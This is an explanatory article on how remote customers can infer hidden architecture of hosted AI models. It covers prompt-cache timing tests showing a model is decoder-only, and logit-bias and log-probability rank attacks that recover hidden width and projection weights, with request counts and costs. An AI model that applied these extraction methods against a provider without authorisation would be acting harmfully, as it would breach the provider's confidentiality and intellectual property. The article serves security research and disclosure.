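# How inference caches reveal the architecture of proprietary AI models, and the intellectual-property risk to providers

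## Model architecture, inference caches and what a customer can measure

Companies that sell access to AI models run them on machines they control and send customers only the results. To save computing time, they keep intermediate results in an inference cache and reuse them when a later step or request needs the same work. The time saved depends on the model's architecture, meaning the type of network, the number and width of its layers, and how information moves between parts of a text. Response times, usage figures and hardware behaviour therefore reveal something about the architecture. A customer who measures carefully can work out parts of it that the company has never published.

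Security researchers call an unintended source of information like this a side channel. Something incidental, such as the time an operation takes, depends on a secret and so reveals information about it. Caches are an old example. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks, including Meltdown and Spectre, that used cache timing to extract encryption keys or read data belonging to other programs on the same machine.

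The secret here is the model's architecture, not its weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Someone who knows only the architecture cannot run the model, but companies still guard it. The December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on what they disclose, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself. The basic indicator in that group covers the model's size, components and architecture, and the kinds of input and output it handles. A company that scored zero may have disclosed some of these facts, such as that its chat model takes in text, but it left out others.

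### Layers, width and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. For each token, every layer takes in one vector and outputs another of the same length.

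Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. The layer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. A tutorial from OpenAI uses the example "she sat by the river bank". To update the vector for "bank", the layer takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every token up to that point, scales the results, and converts them into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to sum the tokens' values. "River" receives a large weight, so its value shifts the vector for "bank" toward the riverside meaning and away from the financial one.

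A layer does this many times in parallel, with separate matrices each time. Each parallel copy is an attention head, and the length of its vectors is the head dimension. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the head dimension equals the hidden dimension divided by the number of query heads. Llama 3 8B, whose design Meta has published, has 32 query heads of dimension 128, so its hidden dimension is 4,096.

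In the original design, each query head had its own key and value. Many newer models save memory by having a group of query heads share one key-value head. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 key-value heads, each shared by four query heads.

Transformers also differ in which tokens each token can attend to. In a decoder-only model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, while in a bidirectional encoder it attends to the whole input. Virtually all chat models are decoder-only, as Gu and colleagues note. Embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison, can be either type.

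### Prefill, generation and the KV cache

A decoder-only model answers a prompt in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During generation, also called decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, adding each to the input for the next.

To attend to earlier tokens, each new token needs their keys and values. In a decoder-only model, these don't change once computed, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The serving software therefore stores them in the KV cache, which holds the key and value vectors for every token so far, from every key-value head in every layer. It doesn't store queries, because each query is used only to update its own token.

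The cache greatly reduces computation. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, a model without a cache would process 1,000 tokens to produce the first token of the answer, 1,001 to produce the second, and so on up to 1,199 for the last, a total of 219,900 tokens. With the cache, it processes 1,199 in total.

Prefill processes thousands of tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Generation processes only one token per request at a time, but for each one the chip must read all the weights and the entire KV cache from memory. Singh calculates that Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, needs about 295 arithmetic operations per byte read to run at full speed, and that generating text for a single request involves only about one. The speed of generation, which a customer can time, therefore depends mostly on how many bytes the model has to move, and that number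 reflects its architecture.

### Prompt caching: one miss and one hit

Prompt caching keeps the KV cache for some minutes or hours after an answer is finished, in case another request begins the same way. If a chatbot puts the same ten pages of instructions before every question, the server runs prefill on those pages only once while the cache is kept.

An example from Gu and colleagues shows how this works, if we treat each word as a token and ignore the minimum lengths that real services impose. A customer sends "The quick brown fox jumps". The service looks for a stored prompt with the same beginning and finds none, which is called a cache miss. The model therefore runs prefill on all five tokens, and the service stores their keys and values.

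Next the customer sends "The quick brown fox runs". The first four tokens match the stored prompt, so the service loads their keys and values and the model processes only "runs". This is a cache hit, and the answer should begin sooner.

The next prompt is "A quick brown fox jumps". Four of its five words match the stored prompt in the same positions, but the result is still a miss because the cache can reuse only a prefix, the unbroken run of matching tokens at the start. After the first layer, the vector for "quick" includes information from the word before it, so its keys and values in the layers above differ depending on whether that word was "The" or "A". A changed token therefore makes the cache unusable for every token after it, but not for those before it.

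A cache hit shortens prefill but does not affect generation. The customer sees this as a shorter time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of output. The effect is larger for longer prompts. In measurements that OpenAI published from its own service, hits were 7% faster than misses for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% faster for prompts above 150,000 tokens.

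### How large the cache is

The amount of memory that one token takes up in the KV cache follows directly from the architecture:

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number**

The 2 stands for one key and one value. For a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers, each token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. Llama 3.1 8B has this layout, and *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) gives the same figure. The paper puts the plain text of a token at about 4.5 bytes, so the cached form is about 29,000 times larger.

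At that rate, the cache for a conversation of 131,072 tokens (128K) takes up 16 GiB, about as much as the model's weights, which are 8 billion numbers of 2 bytes each. If a machine served only this conversation, it would read roughly twice as many bytes for each new token as in a short chat, and each token would take roughly twice as long.

Small differences in design change the figure a great deal. *Vicuna-7B*, an older open model, has the same depth and head dimension but no sharing between heads, and *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates that its cache is four times as large. Hybrid models reduce the figure by replacing most of their attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size state however long the text grows. Only the remaining full-attention layers count in the formula. Qwen3.6-27B has 16 of these among its 64 layers, according to *Minima-KV* (2026).

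| Model | Layers that count | Key-value heads | Head dimension | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 128 | 57,344 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 4 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8 | 128 | 131,072 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 8 | 128 | 327,680 |
| Vicuna-7B | 32 | 32 | 128 | 524,288 |

The formula does not cover models that compress each layer's keys and values into one short vector, as DeepSeek's do. For these models, the cache memory per token is the number of layers times the length of the vector times the bytes per number. Singh calculates 69,120 bytes per token for DeepSeek-V2, which has 60 layers and vectors of 576 numbers.

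Inferring a model's architecture from its cache size is much harder than calculating the cache size from the architecture. Someone who learned that a secret model uses 131,072 bytes of cache per token would know only the product of the factors in the formula. Halving the layers and doubling the heads gives the same number, and so does storing twice as many numbers at half the precision. The figure also reveals little about the model's total size. Mixtral 8x7B has several times as many weights as Llama 3 8B but exactly the same cache size per token. An outsider needs other measurements to separate the factors.

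### The processor cache is something else

The caches built into computer chips are separate from the provider's store of prompt state. A processor cache is a small, fast memory inside a CPU or GPU that holds copies of data the chip has recently read from its much larger and slower main memory. The hardware fills and empties it automatically, on a CPU usually 64 bytes at a time, and the contents may last only a fraction of a second. Software manages the provider's store of prompt state, which is kept in main memory, in the memory attached to the GPU or on disk. Each token in that store can take up a hundred kilobytes or more.

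Both can leak because a lookup is faster when the item is already in the cache. Programs that belong to different owners sometimes share a processor cache, and the activity of one then changes how quickly the other's memory reads finish.

### Who is watching, and from where

Most of the evidence on architecture leaks was gathered with the access of a remote customer, who can send any prompt, read the response and time it. Gu and colleagues limited the output to a single token, so that the total response time equaled the time to first token (TTFT). More than half of the services they tested also returned a time measured on the provider's side, often in an undocumented field. Some providers even report how many tokens of the prompt came from the cache.

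Remote timing measurements are noisy, and only part of the delay depends on the model. According to Epoch AI, a research group that has timed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the measured time to first token (TTFT) includes uploading the request, network delay, routing and queueing, the cache lookup, prefill, generating the first token, and sending it back. Repeating the measurement helps, as do long prompts, because prefill can then take many seconds and outweigh the other delays.

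The other observer is a co-located tenant, someone whose own program runs on the same physical machine as the model. Cloud companies often divide one machine among several customers, so this can happen without anyone breaking in. A tenant can monitor the processor cache while the model computes, which gives a far more detailed signal than response times do. But getting a program onto the same machine is difficult, and a provider that doesn't share its machines has no co-located tenants.

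For a remote customer, what matters is whose stored prompts can produce a hit. Providers set this with a rule of cache isolation, and there are four common levels:

- **User:** a request can reuse only what the same user sent before.
- **Workspace:** members of one workspace, a subdivision that an organisation sets up for a team or project, reuse each other's entries.
- **Organisation:** everyone under the same account and bill draws on one cache.
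- **Global:** any customer's request can hit an entry that any other customer created.

Global cache sharing is the dangerous kind for privacy, because a stranger can send a guessed prompt and learn from a fast response that someone else sent it recently. Seven of the seventeen providers that Gu and colleagues audited in autumn 2024 allowed it. The largest developers now rule it out. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, different organisations never share caches. Workspaces within an organisation don't share them on Anthropic's own service either, but they can on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. OpenAI also keeps each organisation's caches separate, and developers can attach a key to each request to separate their own users from one another.

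Even with one cache per user, the strictest level, a customer can send the same prompt twice and time both requests to compare a cache miss with a hit. The model that handles those requests is the same one that serves every other customer.

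## How reuse of a shared prefix reveals a decoder-only model

A customer can find out whether a service caches prompts by sending the same prompt twice. To learn something about the model, the customer has to change the ending of the second prompt. If the two prompts share their first few thousand tokens and the second gets a faster response than an entirely new prompt would, the service must have reused its work on the shared part, which only some kinds of model allow.

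### What a token's vector depends on

Take "The quick brown fox jumps" and "The quick brown fox runs" again, and follow the vector for "fox" up through the layers.

In a decoder-only model, "fox" attends to "The", "quick", "brown" and itself, so its vector after the first layer depends only on those four words. The second layer combines the first-layer vectors of the same four words, and each of those depends only on words at or before its own position. The vector for "fox" therefore still depends only on the first four words after the second layer, and the same is true after every later layer. The keys and values for these words are the same whether the sentence ends in "jumps" or "runs", so a service can reuse them without changing the result.

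In a bidirectional encoder, "fox" also attends to the last word. Its vector after the first layer differs between the two sentences, and so do its keys and values in every layer above. If h(i, l) is the vector of token i after layer l, and the input has n tokens, the two cases are:

**decoder-only: h(i, l) depends on h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1)**

**bidirectional encoder: h(i, l) depends on h(1, l−1), …, h(n, l−1)**

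An encoder can reuse only the keys and values of its first layer, because it computes them before any attention takes place. In a model with a dozen or more layers, this saves little computation. Reusing keys and values from later layers would mix in vectors computed from a different sentence and make the output wrong.

The inference has four steps:

1. Two prompts share a long prefix and have different suffixes.
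2. The second gets a faster response than prompts with no shared prefix do, so the service reused stored work on the prefix.
3. A bidirectional encoder cannot reuse that work when the suffix changes.
4. The model is therefore not a bidirectional encoder. If it is a Transformer of one of the two kinds, it is decoder-only.

A fast response to an exact repeat of a text would reveal much less, because any service can store the result and return it when the same text arrives again, whatever model produced it.

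Serving software applies the same rule. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. According to its *Features* page, among models that return vectors, it supports prefix caching only for those with causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It does not support prefix caching for models that pair an encoder with a decoder.

### The audit of seventeen providers

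Gu and colleagues ran their tests in September and October 2024, published the results in February 2025 and presented them that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Response times over the internet vary for many reasons, so they used a statistical test to compare two groups of timings. The null hypothesis was that both groups came from the same distribution, as they would if the service had no cache.

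For the first group, the cache misses, they timed 5,000-token prompts of random letters separated by spaces. Fahey (2026) used the same kind of prompt in a later audit and explains in *CacheProbe* that a letter with a space before it is exactly one token in most tokenizers, so the tester can control the prompt's length. Random letters also prevent accidental cache hits. With 26 possible letters, the chance that two prompts share even their first ten is less than one in 100 trillion.

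For the second group, the intended cache hits, they first sent a new random prompt one or more times to prime the cache. They then timed a prompt that kept the first 4,750 tokens (95%) and replaced the last 250. Each group contained 250 timings.

They compared the groups with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any cutoff, say 300 milliseconds, one can count what share of the intended hits arrived by then and what share of the misses did. The test statistic D is the largest amount by which the first share exceeds the second at any cutoff. The test is one-sided because a cache should make responses faster, not slower. With 250 timings in each group, the probability of a gap of at least D under the null hypothesis is approximately:

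**p ≈ exp(−2 × D² × (250 × 250) / (250 + 250)) = exp(−250 × D²)**

Gu and colleagues reported caching only when p was below 10⁻⁸, which requires D to be at least about 0.27. This means that by some cutoff time, the share of intended hits that had arrived had to be at least 27 percentage points higher than the share of misses. At this threshold, a thousand tests on services without caches would have about a one in 100,000 chance of producing a false alarm.

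The audit detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of them shared the cache among all users, but the inference about architecture doesn't depend on whose prompt filled the cache. Finding that a chat model is decoder-only was unsurprising, since nearly all of them are. The audit's only new finding about a proprietary architecture concerned an embedding model.

### The case of text-embedding-3-small

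OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, which customers use for search, clustering and recommendations. OpenAI had not published the model's architecture. It could plausibly have been an encoder or a decoder, since the best open-weight embedding models include both, as Gu noted in an earlier Stanford project report on the same work.

Embedding models are convenient to time. According to AWS's *Pooling models on Trainium*, they run only prefill and generate no tokens, so apart from network and queueing delays, all of the response time comes from the stage that a cache hit shortens. But usage data doesn't help the customer identify a hit, since the sample response in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide includes the number of prompt tokens and the total, but not the number of cached tokens.

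Gu and colleagues needed 25 priming requests before each timed request to detect the effect, probably because a large service spreads its requests over many servers, each with its own cache. If requests were assigned at random among 25 servers, the timed request would have a 4% chance of reaching a server that holds the prefix after one priming request, and a 64% chance after 25. The test requires a 27-point gap, which a group of timed requests with 64% real hits could produce but a group with 4% hardly ever could.

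Even then, someone who used a single timing to judge whether a request had hit the cache would often be wrong. The average precision was about 0.78. This measure is the share of the fastest timings that belong to the hit group, averaged over different cutoffs in a ranking from fastest to slowest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 when the groups are the same size. But the architecture stays the same from one request to the next, so a tester can combine hundreds of noisy timings into one reliable answer.

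The test is also cheap. If each of the 250 intended hits needs 25 priming requests, the tester sends about 34 million tokens, including those for misses. That costs about 68 cents at the $0.02 per million tokens listed on OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small* page.

Gu and colleagues also checked that the embedding changed when the suffix changed. Without this check, a fast response could still have come from an encoder if the service cut off the end of a long text or returned a stored vector for a text it judged similar enough. In either case, both endings would have produced the same vector. The vectors differed, so the service had read the new ending.

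The cache also left an unexpected trace in the embeddings themselves, which differed between hits and misses by about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, too little to matter for search. Gu and colleagues guessed that OpenAI stores the cached keys and values at lower precision to save memory, which is plausible but hard to confirm. *From Models to Services*, a survey of security research on hosted models by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), lists batching, hardware and low-level software as harmless causes of numerical differences in the output of the same model. A hit also changes the calculation, since the chip processes 250 tokens at once instead of the 5,000 a miss requires, and the order of additions can affect the rounding. Either way, the difference fits a service that resumed a calculation partway through rather than one that looked up a finished vector.

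Neither these checks nor the timings can rule out one alternative to a decoder-only model. A service could split a long text into pieces, run an encoder on each separately and combine the results. It could then reuse the vectors for the early pieces, and the final embedding would still change with the ending. However, OpenAI's earlier research suggests a decoder-only model.

*Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an earlier family of embedding models. OpenAI started from GPT models, which are decoder-only, and trained them further to give related texts similar vectors. It added a special token to the end of the input and used that token's vector from the last layer as the embedding of the whole text. The last token is the natural choice in a decoder-only model because it is the only one that can attend to the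 whole input. vLLM's *Pooling Models* page lists the last token as the default for GPT-like models and the first token for models like BERT, a bidirectional encoder.

An outsider who knew the 2022 paper therefore had good reason to suspect a decoder before any timing test, but could not be sure. The vectors in that family had 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 12,288 numbers, none of which matches text-embedding-3-small, so it is not simply one of those models under a new name. A developer can also start from a decoder and end up with a model that isn't one. *Causal2Vec* (2025) describes two methods, GritLM and LLM2Vec, that take a decoder-only model and remove the restriction on looking ahead, which makes its attention bidirectional. A timing test would classify such a model with the encoders, because the test detects how attention works in the finished model and gives no direct evidence of what the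 developer started from.

The cache hit may also hint that OpenAI's model takes its embedding from the last token. Some embedding models instead average the last-layer vectors of all tokens. The KV cache holds keys and values but not those vectors, so a service that reused only the KV cache could not compute the average. For models that return one vector per text, vLLM therefore allows prefix caching only when the vector comes from the last token. OpenAI may run different software that stores more than the KV cache, but reading from the last token fits both the timings and the 2022 design.

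### Recurrent and hybrid models

The fourth step of the inference assumed that the model was a Transformer. The layers that hybrid models use in place of most of their attention are recurrent: each reads the tokens in order and keeps a fixed-size summary of them, called its state. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixChain*, describe the update that several current designs share. At each token the layer scales down the old state and adds a contribution from the new token:

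**state after token t = decay × state after token t−1 + update from token t**

The state after 4,750 tokens depends only on those tokens, so a service that has saved a copy can continue from it with any ending. A hit on a shared prefix is therefore possible for a hybrid or a purely recurrent model. The hit rules out a model in which the processing of early tokens depends on later ones.

In autumn 2024 this was very unlikely. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Marconi*, found that no existing serving system supported prefix caching for hybrid models, and built the first one that did. By late 2026 hybrids were common. Wang and colleagues list Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 as examples, and report that vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving program, both save recurrent states for reuse. The same experiment on an unknown model today would leave more designs possible than it did for Gu and colleagues.

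The exact pattern of cache hits might separate hybrids from ordinary Transformers. The KV cache has a separate entry for each token, so a service can keep the first 4,750 entries and drop the rest. A recurrent state cannot be divided this way because each number in it mixes contributions from many tokens, as Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*. The layer also overwrites the state at every step. In a small example from *HiState* (2026), the service has kept the state S7 but needs the earlier state S5. It cannot recover S5 from S7, so it has to process the prefix again, even though the attention layers' keys and values for that prefix are still in the cache.

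Services avoid this by saving copies of the state, called checkpoints, along the way. These are large. Wang and colleagues put one checkpoint at about 75 MiB for Qwen3.8-27B, as much as the KV cache for 1,200 tokens, and at 222 MiB for Kimi K3, as much as 8,200 tokens. Services can therefore afford only a few. For attention-only models, by contrast, *FrontierReplay* (2026) describes reuse in pages of 16 tokens. If a 5,000-token prompt departs from a stored one after token 4,750, the amount of work left depends on the arrangement:

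| What the service has stored | Tokens reused | Tokens to process |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only, pages of 16 tokens | 4,736 | 264 |
| Hybrid, a checkpoint every 256 tokens | 4,608 | 392 |
| Hybrid, one checkpoint at the end of the stored prompt | 0 | 5,000 |

A tester could move the point where the prompts diverge a little at a time and measure how the saving grows. Growth in wide steps would suggest a hybrid. In the last row, the tester would see no saving and might mistake a hybrid for an encoder or a service without a cache. Marconi complicates the test further because it saves a checkpoint at a fork only after a second prompt has created the fork. That second prompt would miss the cache, and a third that diverged at the same point would hit it.

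Engineers are already making these steps smaller, simply to save computation. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) places a limited number of checkpoints where they should save the most work, given how future requests are likely to overlap. Wang and colleagues compress checkpoints by a factor of 31 to 56, so many more fit in memory. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) avoids stored checkpoints and aims to let hybrids reuse prefixes as finely as attention-only models do. If methods like these become standard, the pattern of cache hits will no longer distinguish hybrids from attention-only models.

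### When the timings show nothing

The audit detected no caching at nine of the 17 providers, but this is not evidence about their models' architecture. The service may have no prompt cache, requests may reach servers that do not hold the prefix, or the time saved may be too small to distinguish from noise. A tester would have to rule out all three explanations before treating the lack of a speed-up as evidence of an encoder.

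DeepSeek, for example, cached prompts at the time, yet Gu and colleagues could not detect this from its response times. Fahey also failed to detect caching from the response times of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in November and December 2025, using 4,096-token prompts, a 95% shared prefix, 250 pairs of timings and the same threshold of 10⁻⁸. OpenAI's usage data showed cached tokens, but hits averaged 0.784 seconds and misses 0.825, and the p-value of 0.13 was far above the threshold. At Groq, another provider, the usage data also showed caching, but hits were slower on average than misses, at 0.766 seconds against 0.460.

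*CacheSolidarity* (2026) helps explain such results. It finds that the strength of the timing signal depends on prefix length, model size, system load and hardware. A small model on a fast chip may finish prefill so quickly that the time saved by skipping most of it is smaller than the random variation in network delay. Longer prompts and more repetitions make the signal easier to detect, but a missing signal still doesn't prove that the service does not cache. If the usage data includes cached-token counts, the tester can use those instead of timings, and the inference from a changed suffix works the same way.

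### How many bits the answer is worth

The value of the answer depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If p is the tester's initial probability that the model is decoder-only, and the test settles the matter, the expected gain is:

**H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

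| Initial probability of a decoder-only model | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 80% | 0.72 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bit |
| 99% | 0.08 bit |

A tester who knows nothing about an embedding model might reasonably start with a 50% probability that it is decoder-only, in which case the test provides about one bit of information. Someone who had read OpenAI's 2022 paper might have started at 80% or 90% for text-embedding-3-small and learned less. For a chat model, a reasonable starting probability is 99%, so the test provides only about 0.08 bit and is hardly worth running for this purpose.

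These figures assume that the test always gives an answer, which it does not. Suppose that a decoder-only model produces a detectable hit with probability 8/17, the rate at which Gu and colleagues found caching among providers, and that an encoder never does. For a tester who starts with a 50% probability that the model is a decoder, the expected information gain then falls from 1 bit to about 0.29. Under these assumptions, a hit still settles the question, but a null result only lowers the probability of a decoder to about 35%. The 8/17 rate is a rough stand-in because it comes from a mixed group of services, not from embedding models alone.

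### What changed after disclosure

In October 2024 Gu and colleagues reported their results to every provider where they had detected caching, then waited more than 60 days to publish. At least five providers made changes, such as turning off cache sharing between organisations and documenting their caching more clearly. In tests a year later, Fahey found no sharing between separate accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks when customers connected to them directly.

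Caching within a single account still worked at all three, which is enough for the architecture test because customers can run it using only their own cached prompts.

Zhou and colleagues count the discovery about OpenAI's embedding model as a breach of the model's confidentiality, and the recovery of other people's prompts as a breach of the users' confidentiality. But their table of attacks puts all cache timing under one heading, at the boundary between customers. Although that is the right place for prompt theft, the architecture test crosses only the boundary between a customer and the provider, so the repairs that followed the audit did not stop it.

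## Recovering the hidden dimension from output probabilities

The main published way for a remote customer to learn a model's hidden dimension, or width, uses the probabilities that some services return with each token of an answer. It doesn't involve a cache, but it still matters for timing leaks because the method that estimates depth from response times needs the width as an input.

### Why the outputs reveal the width

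After the last layer, a model takes the vector h of the latest token and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, show how strongly the model favours each token as the next one. The calculation is a single multiplication by a learned matrix W, the projection matrix:

**z = W × h**

Here z is the list of logits, and h contains d numbers, where d is the width. W has d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary size is far larger than d. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096, so it computes all 128,256 logits from the 4,096 numbers in h.

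A toy model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens illustrates the consequence. The table gives its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a customer can see the logits but not W or h. The third output is exactly twice the first plus the second, so from the first two outputs and the third's logits for tokens A and B (5 and 5), the customer could have predicted its remaining logits (10, 5 and 10). The same is true of every further prompt, because h has only two numbers and every output is therefore a weighted sum of any two independent outputs.

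The rank of a collection of outputs is the number of independent outputs in it. It can't exceed d, however many prompts the customer sends, and with enough varied prompts it almost always reaches d.

Real outputs contain rounding errors, so none is an exact mixture of the others. Testers put the outputs in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how far the outputs extend along a series of perpendicular directions, from longest to shortest. For the toy model, these values are about 18.3, 5.5 and 0. In a real model, the first d values are large and the rest are tiny but not zero, so the width is the number of values before the sudden drop.

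Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, located this drop by finding the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. They first tested the method on six open models whose widths they knew:

| Model | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
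| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The one larger error, for GPT-2 Small, arose because about a dozen of the model's 768 dimensions carry so little signal that rounding errors hide them at its normal precision. When Carlini and colleagues ran the model with 64-bit numbers, all 768 appeared. The method therefore measures how many dimensions detectably affect a model's output, which can be slightly fewer than the model has.

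A difference of one in the measured width can also reveal which type of normalisation a model uses. Normalisation rescales h just before the final multiplication. One common type, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed vector that hides the loss. If the tester subtracts the average output from every output, the fixed vector cancels and the measured width falls by one. With RMSNorm, the other common type, the width stays the same. Carlini and colleagues used this test to show that two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had LayerNorm.

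### Getting full outputs from a restricted interface

Commercial services return at most log probabilities, not logits. A token's log probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, and it equals the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary. For the first prompt in the toy example the constant is 5.19, so token E has a log probability of −0.19, or a probability of about 83%. Subtracting the vocabulary's average log probability from each token's log probability removes the constant. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that the probabilities obey the same limit of d dimensions as the logits.

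A harder problem was that OpenAI returned log probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens. Both teams got around this with logit bias, a setting that lets customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word or encourage it. Adding a large bias B to four tokens pushes them into the top five, next to R, the token that was already the likeliest. If y is a log probability that the service returns, then for each of the four tokens i:

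**z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B**

Each request therefore reveals four logits relative to R's. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt. A tester who needs only the width can stop after slightly more than d tokens, because that part of the matrix almost always has the same rank as the whole.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

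| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the projection matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The team also extracted the full projection matrices of ada and babbage, up to an unknown d × d transformation, for under $20 in total. These matrices consist of weights, so the attack recovered more than architecture. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, because the operations between layers are not linear.

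Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and tested a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the width was 4,096, reasoning that developers often choose powers of two and that corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent width. With 504 corrupted outputs, a width of 4,096 would look like 4,600.

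The guess is plausible but far from certain. The width of babbage-002 is not a power of two, and 4,608, a multiple of 512, lies within the measured range. Outsiders can't check the guess against the other team's result, which remains unpublished.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the vulnerable services in December 2023, according to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this method.

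The attack was still possible after the change, but it took more requests. A tester can find a token's logit without seeing any probabilities by adjusting the token's logit bias until the model starts to choose it. The best version that Carlini and colleagues developed took 3.7 requests per logit, about 15 times as many as before.

Removing logit bias altogether seemed a more complete solution. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it.

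### NightVision: one log probability at a time

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a tester can estimate the width without full outputs or logit bias. In its first phase, the paper's method, NightVision, needs only the log probability of the token that the model produces.

The difficulty is that each request now fills in just one entry of the matrix, and the model picks which one. To compute singular values, the tester needs the same tokens for every prompt, including tokens that the model would rarely choose. NightVision collects them in four steps:

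1. Find 20,000 prompts after which the next token is very hard to predict. Five random characters from sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji work well, because the model has seen few texts like them.
2. Send each prompt up to a million times and record the token and its log probability. Ellis and colleagues set the temperature to 2, which halves all the logits and so makes unlikely tokens more common. For one prompt, this cut the combined probability of the 100 likeliest tokens from 68% to 14%.
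3. Arrange the results with one row per prompt and one column per token. Delete the row or column with the largest share of gaps, and repeat until no gaps remain. More than d rows and d columns have to survive.
4. Estimate the width from the singular values of what is left, and round it up to a multiple of 128, since most developers choose such widths.

The last step is much less reliable than in the 2024 attacks because the singular values decline smoothly, with no sudden drop. NightVision instead looks for a bend in the curve. For OLMo-3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, it narrowed the search to widths between 3,585 and 4,730 and then picked one close to the true value.

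Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with widths from 576 to 4,096. The average error was 23%. The estimate was within 10% for twelve models, including four for which it was exact. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

The largest errors were between 49% and 64%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search range ended at 3,077, short of the true 4,096, even after a million samples per prompt. Ellis and colleagues think more samples would correct such cases, since too few make a model look narrower than it is. Someone testing a secret model could check whether the estimate was still rising as samples accumulated. But wider models need more samples, and the experiments included none wider than 4,096. LLaMA 65B, which Carlini and colleagues measured exactly in 2024, is twice that width.

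Knowing a model's exact width is not enough to determine its size. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both among the 32 test models, have a width of 2,048, but the first has 1.2 billion weights and the second has 30.5 billion. NightVision's second phase therefore uses response times to estimate depth and total size.

### What it would take on a commercial service

Ellis and colleagues did not run NightVision on any commercial model. On the models they tested, it typically needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. By their calculation, this is 12 to 190 times as many as the logit-bias attack needs. The real gap is probably larger, because they counted the tokens NightVision needed to come within 30% of the true width, whereas the logit-bias attack usually recovers it exactly. They also used a slow version of the logit-bias attack for the comparison, one that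 gets one log probability per request instead of five.

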